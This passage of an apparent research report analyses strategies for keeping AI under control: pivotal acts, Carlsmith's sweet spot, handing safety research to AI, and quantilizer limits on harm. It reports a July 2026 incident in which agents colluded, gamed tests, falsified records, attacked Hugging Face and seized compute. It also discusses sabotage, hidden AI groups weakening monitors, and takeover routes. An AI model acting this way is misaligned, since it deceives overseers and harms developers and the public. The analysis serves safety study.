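where x is the capability of AI and k is the strength with which better AI speeds up further progress. The time left before the curve becomes infinite is then 1/(kx). Kosoy suggests that there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in everyday ways and another for AI designed specifically to improve itself. The second starts lower but has a larger k.

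When the second curve overtakes the first, x is the same on both. If k is ten times larger on the second, progress becomes ten times as fast, and work that would have taken ten more years takes one. Capability never jumps, so anyone tracking only the best systems' capability would see nothing unusual until the new curve had taken over. In this model, smooth progress can still lead to a nasty surprise. Whether a second curve exists is an empirical question, and Kosoy bases her belief that one does on her own theoretical work.

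Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects superintelligence to arrive more abruptly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he argues that today's language models will never become superintelligent, and that researchers will eventually discover a much more powerful kind of learning algorithm. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could train and run a system as capable and as fast as a human. He also thinks it might take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years.

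If those numbers are right, aligned systems would have no time to spread through the economy, and the new system might take over before its developer deployed it. Byrnes admits he could be wrong about language models, and he doesn't defend that part of his case. The estimate for the gaming GPU is based largely on opinions about which computations the brain performs. His scenario is coherent and would leave little room for Christiano's plan, but someone who expects superintelligence to come from language models has no particular reason to accept its numbers.

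Gradual progress also makes a pivotal act harder to carry out. One participant in the debate between Bensinger and Christiano noted that if slightly weaker AIs have already shaped the world, they will have used up the easy advantages. An AI would then have to compete with the best of them to do anything decisive, so Yudkowsky's plan would need the same competitive alignment as Christiano's.

#### Kosoy's "AI defense system"

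Kosoy prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI because she thinks the phrase "pivotal act" brings in too many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. Her term doesn't specify what the system would look like, so it could presumably cover one laboratory's machine or a network of defences that many countries build and run.

Her version drops the demand for a single act by a single actor but keeps the demand for very capable AI. She thinks that solving alignment means designing an aligned AI capable enough for use in such a system. She also doubts that developers can design one by dividing the work into small pieces for humans to check one at a time. A complicated argument may require its reader to learn a new way of thinking, and nobody can learn that from one small piece of the argument.

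### Attackers' advantage without a sudden takeoff

A gradual takeoff doesn't remove the danger if attacking is much easier than defending. Seth Herd argues this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), assuming that AIs reliably follow human orders. Without a pivotal act, more and more people get such AIs and face a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking even though all would be better off if nobody did. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AI rapidly improves itself and its weapons. One vicious person could be enough to cause disaster, even if alignment is solved.

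Bensinger raised a similar objection with Christiano. Suppose that five years after AGI is invented, people have aligned systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones. Bensinger thinks people would still have to perform a pivotal act immediately or die. Otherwise, their survival would depend on every unaligned system happening not to find a way to kill everyone.

Christiano objected to the phrase "just happen not to be able to", because one could equally say that terrorists just happen not to be able to kill everybody. Terrorists may get more opportunities as technology improves, but he thinks this will happen gradually enough for societies to respond with the defences and treaties he is counting on, starting with defences against bioterrorism. Once alignment is competitive, he expects people who deliberately cause trouble to be a larger share of the problem than unaligned AI.

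He accepts that the world may eventually need strong international coordination. But he sees little reason to think that it will come from a single act, or that people today have to plan it. MIRI's researchers seemed to him to believe that a strong world government is more likely to come from an AI laboratory taking over the world than from gradual political change or conflict among states. He found this surprising and thought they had not argued for it. He also expects states to resist any laboratory strong enough to impose a ban, since it could impose anything else too. (Another participant complained that Christiano had not argued for his own side of this either, and he agreed that he was partly just stating his opinion.)

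Neither of them showed how large the attackers' advantage is. Byrnes has listed some reasons to expect one. An out-of-control AI can steal resources, lie, and start wars, pandemics or blackouts, and it doesn't have to get many humans with different goals to cooperate. In *Foom & Doom 1* he adds that, after very little preparation, such AIs could kill everyone and keep the world running for themselves, and he refers to his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* for the details. If he is right, an AI would not need decades of robot-building before it could do without people.

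A reader replied to Byrnes that humans would be very hostile to any AI that they had not verified to be good, or that they caught lying and stealing. Byrnes said he would be dramatically more optimistic if people could verify that an AI was good, but that this looked hard or impossible. A clever AI would behave well until it could win. A less clever one might get caught several times, and each correction might teach it to avoid detection rather than to be honest.

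The number of possible attackers matters as much as the advantage each one has. Suppose that n actors can build a lethal AI, that each has a probability r per year of releasing one that attacks, and that defences stop a fraction b of the attacks. If the attacks are independent, humanity survives for T years with probability

(1 − r(1 − b))^(nT)

Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to train a superintelligence once the new kind of algorithm is known. The figures below take r as 5 per cent and T as five years, and are only illustrations:

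| Actors able to build lethal AI | Share of attacks that defences stop | Chance of surviving five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 28% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 99.999% | 98% |

Good defences are enough when only five actors have the technology, and many people and modest AIs might build them piece by piece. But if ten thousand have it, the defences would have to stop all but about one attack in 100,000, and it is hard to believe that defences built gradually would be that reliable. People who expect the technology to spread widely therefore have good reason to want someone to stop it from spreading.

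Real attacks would not be independent. A single flaw might let many similar attacks through, which would hurt the defenders. But a failed attack would frighten governments into reducing the number of actors. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives several reasons to expect failed attacks. An AI that expects its developers to replace it might attack despite a small chance of success, because waiting would leave it with none. Another might misjudge its strength or have a goal much smaller than taking over the world. The essay calls it plausible that people will see early attacks from AIs no stronger than humanity.

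Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* quotes his argument that hunting every wolf takes a dominant power that watches everybody, and that a powerful AI could seize that power's machinery and use it to attack. This is a serious problem for pivotal acts too, since they create that kind of machinery. A commenter doubted that anyone would build the armour beforehand, noting that even after COVID, governments neither shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in fast defences.

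### Weak governments and MIRI's change of course

That pessimism about governments also supports premise 4, but MIRI has since become more hopeful about them. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that from 2000 to about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, and has since turned to warning the world about the race to build it. Its 2024 strategy update dates the new strategy to 2023 and gives the policy objective as an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI thought governments had become more likely to act because policymakers were discussing extinction risk more often and more sensibly.

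In November 2025 its governance team published a draft agreement that governments might sign, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to halt dangerous advances, mainly by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting certain research, while people keep access to current, safe AI applications. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also called for an international body to monitor development, and compared the task to historical arms control. He acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

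MIRI (2026) still holds that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. It now asks governments to agree on a halt and enforce it. Yudkowsky has called for stricter terms than an agreement among willing states. He would shut down all large computing clusters and training runs, with no exception for militaries, and lower the permitted amount of computing as algorithms improve. He wants governments to fear a violation of the ban more than a war.

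Yudkowsky also hopes that people will use the time to make humans more intelligent. In a remark quoted under MIRI's strategy update, he said he no longer believed that this civilization would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it cannot tell real alignment research from bogus research. He said it would need to augment human intelligence first. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, asked why Yudkowsky then relied so heavily on the argument that alignment is hard, since policymakers would be equally unable to tell whether he was right.

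Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he would exempt from a ban AI trained only on biology and not on internet text. Such AI could help make people smarter, which he thinks has a chance of going well, unlike building an extremely smart AI. This gives limited AI an important job, though humans would still have to solve alignment. However, human enhancement is Yudkowsky's own hope, and MIRI's public policy work centres on the halt.

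The change of course weakens part of the original argument. A worldwide halt is the exception Yudkowsky allowed in 2022, and people could impose one without any AI. If a halt is worth pursuing, premise 4 is at most a judgement that governments are unlikely to act, and it no longer follows that an AI with superhuman plans is needed. MIRI now relies on the kind of political change that Christiano thought its researchers underrated, although MIRI wants that change before anyone builds superhuman AI and Christiano expects much of it to come later.

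MIRI has not moved towards the view that many ordinary contributions are enough. An agreement has to be nearly universal, because leaving out even one capable developer makes it fail for the same reason as before. Such an agreement is meant to be as decisive as a pivotal act, though it isn't one as defined here, because AI doesn't make it possible. Modest AI could help, for example by improving the verification that MIRI says world leaders will need in order to trust one another.

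Byrnes's scenario is a problem for this plan as well. A limit on the scale of training works if dangerous AI needs enormous data centres, which governments can find and inspect, but it would do little about a system that somebody can train on a gaming GPU. The plan would then have to rely mostly on its restrictions on research. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results that he calls such regulation a waste of time to discuss.

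## The intermediate view: use modest AI while it is safe, then hand over or hold back

MIRI wants governments to stop AI development before anyone builds a superhuman system, while Christiano expects ordinary AI work to keep pace with the danger. Carlsmith draws on both views in a 2025 essay, arguing that people should use AI for safety work as heavily as they can while it is too weak to take over, and hold back stronger AI whenever safety work falls behind.

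He admits that the first half may sound obvious, but some people reject it because they expect AI to be unhelpful or unsafe for this purpose until humans make radical progress on alignment on their own, perhaps after the intelligence enhancement that Yudkowsky hopes for. He thinks such views carry a heavy burden of proof because they mean giving up the most powerful tool available, though he adds that it is also the most dangerous. AI could even help with human enhancement, for instance by speeding up the brain scanning and animal experiments that researchers would need in order to run a human mind as software.

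### Three security factors and two feedback loops

Carlsmith thinks keeping control of AI depends on three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to slow or stop development when safety requires it.

His simplified model puts capability on a single scale. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most capable AI it has built so far, and its "safety range" extends up to the most capable AI it could use safely. The developer is in danger once the frontier exceeds the range. Safety progress extends the range, restraint holds back the frontier, and risk evaluation shows where both are on the scale.

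AI labour contributes to two feedback loops. In the capabilities feedback loop, better AI does more of the research on improving AI, so the frontier moves faster. In the safety feedback loop, people use safe AI to strengthen the security factors. This makes it safe to use somewhat better AI, which can strengthen those factors further.

Suppose a developer can safely use an AI that handles research tasks that take about a day. The developer has thousands of copies work on tests that detect hidden goals. Those tests make it safe to use an AI that handles week-long tasks, which then builds better tests. But the first AI can also help design a system for month-long tasks, and if the developer trains that system before the tests are ready, its most capable AI will be beyond what it can safely use.

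The plan works as long as the safety loop either outpaces the capabilities loop or restrains it. The drawback of restraint is that a developer that stops improving its AI also stops getting better AI for safety work.

One commenter on the essay asked whose frontier and whose safety range Carlsmith meant, since developers differ in both and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith answered that he had discussed this in an earlier essay and had deliberately used a simpler model. That model leaves out Yudkowsky's careless developer, so in practice a cautious laboratory would also have to use some of its AI labour to restrain rivals.

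### The sweet spot

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a range of AI capability in which two conditions hold. First, the best AIs can radically improve the security factors, if people manage to get them to do that work. Second, no plan these AIs could follow to disempower humanity has more than a trivial chance of success.

The second condition concerns only an AI's power, so an AI that wants to take over can still be in the sweet spot if it would fail. Whether it would fail depends partly on what Carlsmith calls countermeasures, such as security that keeps an AI from copying itself out of the laboratory. Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AI can help build them. The sweet spot may also differ between kinds of work. For example, AI might be able to help rival governments reach an agreement before it can do useful alignment research.

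He calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone". In this zone, AIs could disempower humanity, and people have to rely on them not to. He thinks anyone who builds superintelligence will probably have to enter it eventually. By then, developers would need to know how to shape what their AIs want. The zone is more dangerous when there are many easy ways to take over, and when a few AIs could do it without much coordination.

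The sweet spot is a natural time to slow down, because a pause then gives extra time to both human researchers and useful AIs. An earlier pause gives extra time mainly to human researchers, and a later one means working with AIs that could already take over. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that one year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human research, so even a short pause could matter a great deal.

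Carlsmith doesn't think this settles when to pause. The argument assumes that the world has a limited supply of restraint and should save it for the best moment. Early pauses might make later ones easier by giving governments practice in working together and time to set up inspections. He also thinks people are right to distrust developers who race ahead and promise to stop just before AI becomes too dangerous.

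### How the plan could fail

There may be no period when AIs can greatly improve safety but cannot yet take over. Carlsmith notes that the ability to take over could even come first.

Development could also pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to use it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports having AI do a growing share of safety research, but expects no clear gap in time between the first AI able to do expert-level research on its own and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. It also doubts that safety depends on one brilliant idea for an AI scientist to discover. That is encouraging for modest AI, which is better suited to large amounts of competent work than to rare insights, but the work still has to be done in time.

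Or there may be enough time, but people may be unable to get useful work out of the AIs. Carlsmith lists three core objections, and the first two concern this problem:

- **Evaluation failures.** People cannot judge safety work well enough to tell whether the AI is doing it properly.
- **Differential sabotage.** AIs that want power deliberately do safety work worse than other work.
- **Dangerous rogue options.** Any AI capable and empowered enough to help could also disempower humanity, so developers would have to align it first.

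Weak evaluation makes sabotage easier, but it is a problem even with an honest AI, which might write a convincing argument with a mistake that nobody notices.

Sabotage is most harmful when it is selective, because slowing all research equally would not change whether protection arrives before the danger.

The last objection is to the whole approach. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 critique by Leahy and colleagues, who call it an "ordering error" to rely on AI before aligning it. They think that such plans assume alignment will get solved along the way, but that no one explains how.

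He also has practical worries. The abilities needed for safety work may arrive much later than those needed for capabilities research. There may be too little time left once AI becomes useful, or developers may spend too little on safety. Developers could also use talk of AI for safety to justify building dangerous systems.

### Handing over safety research

OpenAI made a version of this plan its official goal in 2023. Its Superalignment team set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step.

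The earlier essay *Success without dignity* gives a reason to think the first step might be manageable. Its author finds it plausible that aligning "human-level-ish" AI is easy, or even needs no special effort, but also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard". If alignment is easy, aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones before anything more powerful exists.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has a more gradual version of the plan. At first, people still direct the work, and help from AI lets them put far more labour into aligning a system that is just capable enough to take over safety research completely. Once that system is ready, people hand the research over to it, and the AIs become mainly responsible for keeping their successors safe.

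The two stages need different kinds of protection. Before the handover, a misaligned AI can waste money or spoil experiments, but people have a chance to notice and correct it. Greenblatt accepts that serious misalignment after the handover would almost certainly be fatal, and says that AIs running all safety research would be able to take over almost by definition. The handover therefore takes place outside the sweet spot, and people can only prepare for it while they are still inside.

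The system that receives the responsibility may not be modest. In Greenblatt's example, it is better than the top human experts at safety research, AI development and most other research that people do on computers. He expects it to be only slightly more capable than this requires, and not wildly superhuman in general. In this plan, modest AI mainly helps people make that somewhat better system trustworthy.

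### The exchange between Rogero and Greenblatt

In October 2025 Joe Rogero, a writer on AI risk, criticized this plan in a series of posts called *Against Muddling Through*. He wrote them after finding that his replies to reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, needed a longer argument.

In his post of 6 October, he denies that AIs will be "smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to successfully rebel". He calls that combination an unstable equilibrium at best. Even if it is possible in principle, he thinks developers lack the precise tools needed to achieve it, and that the leading laboratories would rush past it anyway in search of greater capability.

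Rogero argues that even ordinary instructions always leave some conflicts unresolved, such as how much accuracy to give up for speed, and an AI that stopped to ask about each one would never finish anything. A useful AI therefore has to understand competing aims and reconcile them. If it is good at this, it can probably do the same with its own aims. An AI doing alignment research would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs really want. Rogero concludes that such an AI would discover that its goals differ from its developers' and ask why it should help them.

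Greenblatt replied that he wasn't counting on the AI failing to notice. He thinks people can get useful work out of some AIs that know they are misaligned, as long as those AIs are too weak to get away with much. He agreed that such AIs could not take over safety research completely. He wants to align the system that does take it over, and he thinks a system slightly better than human experts will be much easier to align than a wildly superhuman one.

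He also thinks it reasonably likely that AIs at this level won't scheme by default, meaning they won't secretly pursue an objective of their own, even after thinking hard about their motives. Rogero thinks current language models are badly misaligned, to the extent that they have goals at all, and doesn't expect this to change. Neither gave the other a decisive reason to change position.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Rogero counts an AI as aligned only if, as a superintelligence, it would steer the world much as humanity would after fully working out its own values. Greenblatt asks only that the AI avoid scheming and reliably try to do what people intend when they leave safety research to it, including on tasks that are hard to check. That would take some stability under reflection and a willingness to accept correction, but not a full set of human values.

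Greenblatt's and Rogero's estimates of the remaining work differ widely. On 9 October, Rogero responded to one of Greenblatt's hypothetical cases, in which a company spends 5 per cent of its resources on reducing the risk of takeover and most of the rest on capabilities. Greenblatt's "really stupid guess", somewhat gloomier than his real view, was that humanity would be fine if more than 100,000 AIs at the handover level could do the equivalent of twenty years' research, each year building on the last, before AI became much more capable. Rogero expects developers at that point to have done about 0.1 per cent of the work of aligning a superintelligence. He is also about 70 per cent confident that any amount of thinking sufficient to solve alignment would be sufficient to defeat humanity.

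Greenblatt's weaker standard answers one of Rogero's arguments. Rogero asks why anyone would need an AI to solve alignment if they could already build a powerful AI with the right goals. Under Greenblatt's standard, people first solve an easier version of the problem, and the resulting AIs work on the harder one. It remains open whether the easier version is much easier. Rogero suspects that aligning even a weak AI would require such a deep understanding of minds that most of it would also apply to superintelligence.

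A commenter compared alignment to digging on a site where nobody knows what lies underneath. If it is all sand, many workers with shovels will finish the job. If there is bedrock under the sand, human-level AI could solve many small problems and then get stuck, because the remaining problems need breakthroughs of genius.

### Whether partial alignment makes stronger systems safer

Rogero thinks partial alignment does basically nothing to make higher capability safe until alignment is very nearly solved. In his view, any AI whose goals conflict with its developers' could better achieve them by seizing power, whether it is 10 or 15 per cent aligned. He compares training against scheming to fitting stronger lids on a drum while the pressure inside keeps rising.

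*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the opposite case, though its author still finds an AI takeover plausible. It describes a "basin of instruction following", in which AIs that follow instructions in some situations help build AIs that follow them in more. Developers might begin with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take an expert twelve months. They then ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks, which works only if building that system is itself a twelve-month task.

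No generation of AI has to align anything vastly smarter than itself, but each needs some way to judge the stronger one that follows. One method is to have many 12-month AIs grade a single 24-month AI. Another is to train the stronger AI on forecasting questions about past events and hide the outcomes from it, so that a weaker grader that knows them can mark its answers.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on each step. Suppose the first AI departs from its instructions in a share e of the situations it meets, and that each generation multiplies this share by k. After n generations the share is

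e × kⁿ

If e is 10 per cent and k is 0.8, e falls to about 1 per cent after ten generations. If k is 1.2, e rises to 62 per cent. These figures are invented. The essay's optimism amounts to the claim that k is plausibly below 1, but nobody has measured k. Even the better result would not reassure Rogero much, because the remaining 1 per cent could include the situation in which an AI sees that it can take over.

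One reader objected that Anthropic's Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks. Developers can check whether it has tampered with a test, but how they would check a claim that some change makes an AI more obedient is much less clear. The author replied that a slightly weaker AI would do the checking at each stage, so humans only have to get the first system right. The plan then depends mostly on that system, which has to be reliable on year-long research that people can still assess.

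Rogero's all-or-nothing view of alignment also seems too strong. An AI could have different values from its users and still have no wish to seize power, or care enough about following instructions that it would refuse a chance to do so. He allows that some combination of narrow abilities and willingness to accept correction might be enough, although he thinks present methods are far from producing it. That concession means partial alignment can matter, but developers need evidence that it lasts as AIs become more capable.

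Without extra effort, AIs may not stay trustworthy as they become more capable. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* notes that AIs with more powerful reasoning that people cannot see are more likely to deceive their developers strategically and work against them. Trustworthy behaviour in a weak system is therefore limited evidence about a stronger one.

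A later incident suggests that safety training can also have side effects. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had prepared to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never sent anything. OpenAI thought the behaviour might come from training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions, but it wasn't sure. If OpenAI is right, an attempt to fix one fault created another, as we would expect to see if k were above 1.

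### The July 2026 attack

The most serious public test of the sweet spot so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was using computer-security problems to test its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. By mistake, some of the problems were impossible to solve. Many agents looked for ways to cheat, and their efforts led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

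METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, sent two of its staff to investigate with Greenblatt. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained false entries made by the agents, all of them small.

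The countermeasures failed. OpenAI's separation of the agents did not hold, and the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In its September report to the UN General Assembly, an international scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that significant losses of control were already happening, and that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

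None of this shows that the agents could have disempowered humanity. The investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated system scored the tests. Carlsmith's second condition therefore probably still held in July 2026, but more because the agents' abilities and aims were limited than because of the barriers around them.

Cotra thinks modest AI may not stay safe to use for long. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that, compared with known cases of cheating from six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of AIs running inside their own developer. The group might then bring in newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of the company's AI development.

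One reader asked how the agents would take over, and doubted that new weapons, superhuman persuasion or a robot army would be available within six months. Another thought Cotra meant that only the hidden group would be feasible by then, and that the later steps would depend on companies and governments giving the agents more and more work. This reading is more plausible, and it means people would still have chances to stop the process if they found out about it.

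IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) quotes a September warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI described the July attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tests. Amodei's warning and OpenAI's description can both be true, because an AI can do great damage while pursuing another goal, without seeking power for its own sake.

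#### Uneven abilities

The sweet spot is harder to find if an AI's abilities improve at different rates. *The Problem*, an essay on the risk of extinction from AI, predicts that weak AIs will have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". If so, an AI could be in the sweet spot for one kind of work but not for another.

For example, Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read themselves during the investigation, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the main agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found the agents often unreliable, but thought they could not have done the analysis manually in the time they had.

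So AI helped evaluate the risk, but it was better at helping with the attack than at explaining it. This is only one case, but it fits Carlsmith's worry that abilities useful for safety may arrive later than dangerous ones. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but were not confident they would have caught any. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks future investigators probably will have one.

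Risk evaluation was also slow compared with the forecasts. After each incident, METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. If Cotra's six-month forecast is roughly right, investigators might finish only one or two full inquiries before the systems become considerably more dangerous.

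Poor risk evaluation can also cause false alarms. When failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators pointed to ordinary technical faults and found no evidence linking the failures to malicious AI. A government that cannot distinguish technical faults from malicious AI will struggle to know when to hold back.

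#### Whether many modest agents form a modest system

Each agent in the attack may well have been modest. Nothing in the investigators' main findings seems beyond a large team of skilled human attackers, so even the agents' joint work may count as modest by this report's definition.

But the sweet spot depends on what the AIs can do together. Seven hundred competent attackers working day and night are much more dangerous than one, even if none of them is a genius. Karnofsky's warning about teams of limited systems applies here, so testing a single copy is not enough. OpenAI may have meant to run many separate agents, but for several days they acted more like an organization.

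*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that thousands of year-long research agents might together be smarter than the greatest geniuses. It asks whether a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. They probably wouldn't, since copying adds to a researcher's power without obviously changing the researcher's motives. But the July agents were not much like that researcher. Many were already willing to cheat, and they often helped one another even when it did nothing for their own tasks. Mother Jones quotes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning shortly before agreeing to an experiment that would make it fail.

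The number of copies matters even more for the handover. The July attack involved about 700 agents for two or three days. Greenblatt roughly guesses that a handover would require more than 100,000 more capable agents doing the equivalent of twenty years' work. Barriers that failed against the smaller group offer little reassurance about the larger one, so by the time of a handover, humanity's safety would depend almost entirely on the agents' goals.

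## Whether many small steps add up, in benefit and in risk

The agents in the July attack combined many ordinary pieces of work into something that none of them could have done alone. A safety project run on modest AI would have to do the same for a good purpose, accumulating benefits while keeping the risks small. The quantilizer is a convenient model for the risk because it puts an exact limit on the harm from a single decision. The rest of this section assumes that people can split the goal into steps and judge each one separately. The numerical examples are illustrations, not results from the cited works.

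### Harms that add up

Suppose a project takes N steps, and at each one the AI picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of what a trusted expert might do next. Suppose also that the expert's expected harm at each step is at most c, whatever happened in the steps before. The single-step limit of c/q then applies to every step in turn. If the project's harm is simply the sum of the steps' harms, its total expected harm is at most

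N × c/q

For 20 steps with q = 0.1 and c at one in a million, this comes to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000. The limit for an expert working alone would be one in 50,000, so the AI's selectivity raises the limit only tenfold.

This supports the view that ordinary contributions are enough. Suppose the project succeeds only if all 20 steps go a particular way, and at each step the expert would choose that way one time in ten. The expert would get every step right with probability 10⁻²⁰. A quantilizer that picked a whole plan at once would need a q of about 10⁻²⁰, which would make its limit on harm meaningless. But one that works step by step needs only choices the expert would make one time in ten. With q = 0.1, it can succeed every time, as long as the score ranks the right choice first at each step, and its limit on harm is still one in 5,000.

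### Harms that appear only in combination

The same arithmetic applies to disasters. If each of 20 choices can become ten times more likely, a particular sequence of all 20 can become 10²⁰ times more likely. That is about 66 bits of selection, where each bit halves the possibilities.

For example, suppose 20 changes to a piece of software each loosen one permission slightly. Any 19 together are harmless, but all 20 let an outsider take control. The expert would make each change one time in ten, and so would make all 20 in one project out of 10²⁰. If each change raises the score because it makes the software more convenient, the quantilizer makes all 20 every time.

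The guarantee fails here because it required the expert's expected harm to be at most c *whatever happened before*. After the first 19 changes, the expert's next choice causes a catastrophe one time in ten. For that step c is 0.1, so c/q is 1 and the limit rules nothing out. Experts were safe only because they almost never reach that point, whereas the quantilizer reaches it routinely. The low limit therefore depends on harm arriving in small, separate amounts, which modest steps do not ensure.

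An expert who could see the whole project might notice 19 loosened permissions and refuse to loosen another, in which case the condition would hold. But an expert who sees only one request to loosen one permission has no particular reason to refuse. This is a problem for the large projects Christiano expects developers to build, in which many AIs each see only their own small task.

A score is unlikely to favour every part of a dangerous combination by chance. This becomes more likely when the same feature, such as convenience or speed, both raises the score and adds to the danger at every step. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, warns that a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that amount to adversarial strategies, and there are vastly more sequences of 20 actions than single actions.

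### Quantilizing the whole project

MIRI acknowledged in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Taylor had looked at a series of independent rounds in which the total score and total hidden cost are the sums of those from each round. Kosoy later extended this to problems where each action changes the situation the AI faces next. Her version still assumes a form of cost independence, in which the hidden penalty at each moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, and the total is a weighted average of these penalties over time.

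Her method limits how much more often the AI visits any state than the expert would, averaged over time. This can deal with the software example if the description of a state includes which permissions are loose. The expert almost never reaches the state with all 20 loosened, so a policy that often leads there does very badly in Kosoy's calculation. However, the calculation treats a wonderful state that the expert almost never reaches in the same way. It protects against improbable disasters by also giving up improbable successes. (She also proved that a computer can find such a policy in a reasonable time, so the difficulty is not mainly one of computation.)

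Carey handles tasks with many steps by treating a complete policy as a single action. The AI then picks from the best-scoring fraction q of whole policies. The limit on harm therefore covers combinations of steps too, because the probability of any complete course of action can rise by at most a factor of 1/q. But q applies to the whole project, so the AI can be less selective at each step. With q = 0.1 over 20 steps, it can be only about as selective as if it discarded the worst 11 per cent of options at each step.

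A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the score of each step varies independently along a bell curve, and measure the improvement over the expert in standard deviations:

| What the AI picks from, over 20 steps | Most that a combination's probability can grow | Average improvement per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of options at each step | 10²⁰ times | 1.75 |
| Best 10% of whole projects | 10 times | 0.39 |
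| Best 0.1% of whole projects | 1,000 times | 0.75 |

The improvement shrinks further as projects get longer. Over 10,000 steps, picking from the best tenth of whole projects improves the average step by only 0.02 standard deviations, so the AI does little more than imitate the expert.

It is also hard to find enough examples of whole projects to learn from. Carey's most selective quantilizer for the hopping robot learned from the best 1 per cent of 3,835 recorded attempts, or about 38, but nobody has records of thousands of vaccine programmes to select from.

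*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) bases its guarantee on a different assumption. The observed reward is false in some states, and an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle in one of them. The proposed agent instead picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ. Its average true reward is then at least δ multiplied by the share of those states where the observed reward is true. If δ is 0.9 and the observed reward is false in one of every hundred such states, the average is at least 0.89.

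This result is useful for tasks where the agent can recover from mistakes. It concerns average reward over unlimited time, in problems where the agent can always move from one state to another. The worst outcomes in the dispute over pivotal acts, such as an AI takeover, would be permanent, and a good average would not help after one of them. The paper notes that its more general limit may be much weaker when a further assumption fails.

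### The effect of volume

Even if harms do add up step by step, a large number of steps makes a small risk matter. Keeping the total expected harm of a million steps below 1 per cent, with q = 0.1, requires

c < 0.01 × 0.1 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹

The expert's average harm per step must therefore be below one in a billion. If harm means a catastrophe, an observer would need to see about three billion consecutive steps without one to be 95 per cent confident of this from experience alone.

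Modest AIs could easily take a million steps. Greenblatt's rough guess for a handover involves more than 100,000 AIs, which would reach that total if each took only ten steps. Human experts taking a million steps would have a similar problem, though without the extra factor of ten from quantilizing. Civilization already survives enormous numbers of expert decisions, presumably in part because people notice most mistakes and correct them before they do much damage. Modest AI can make the same number of decisions in far less time, which leaves people less time to notice mistakes.

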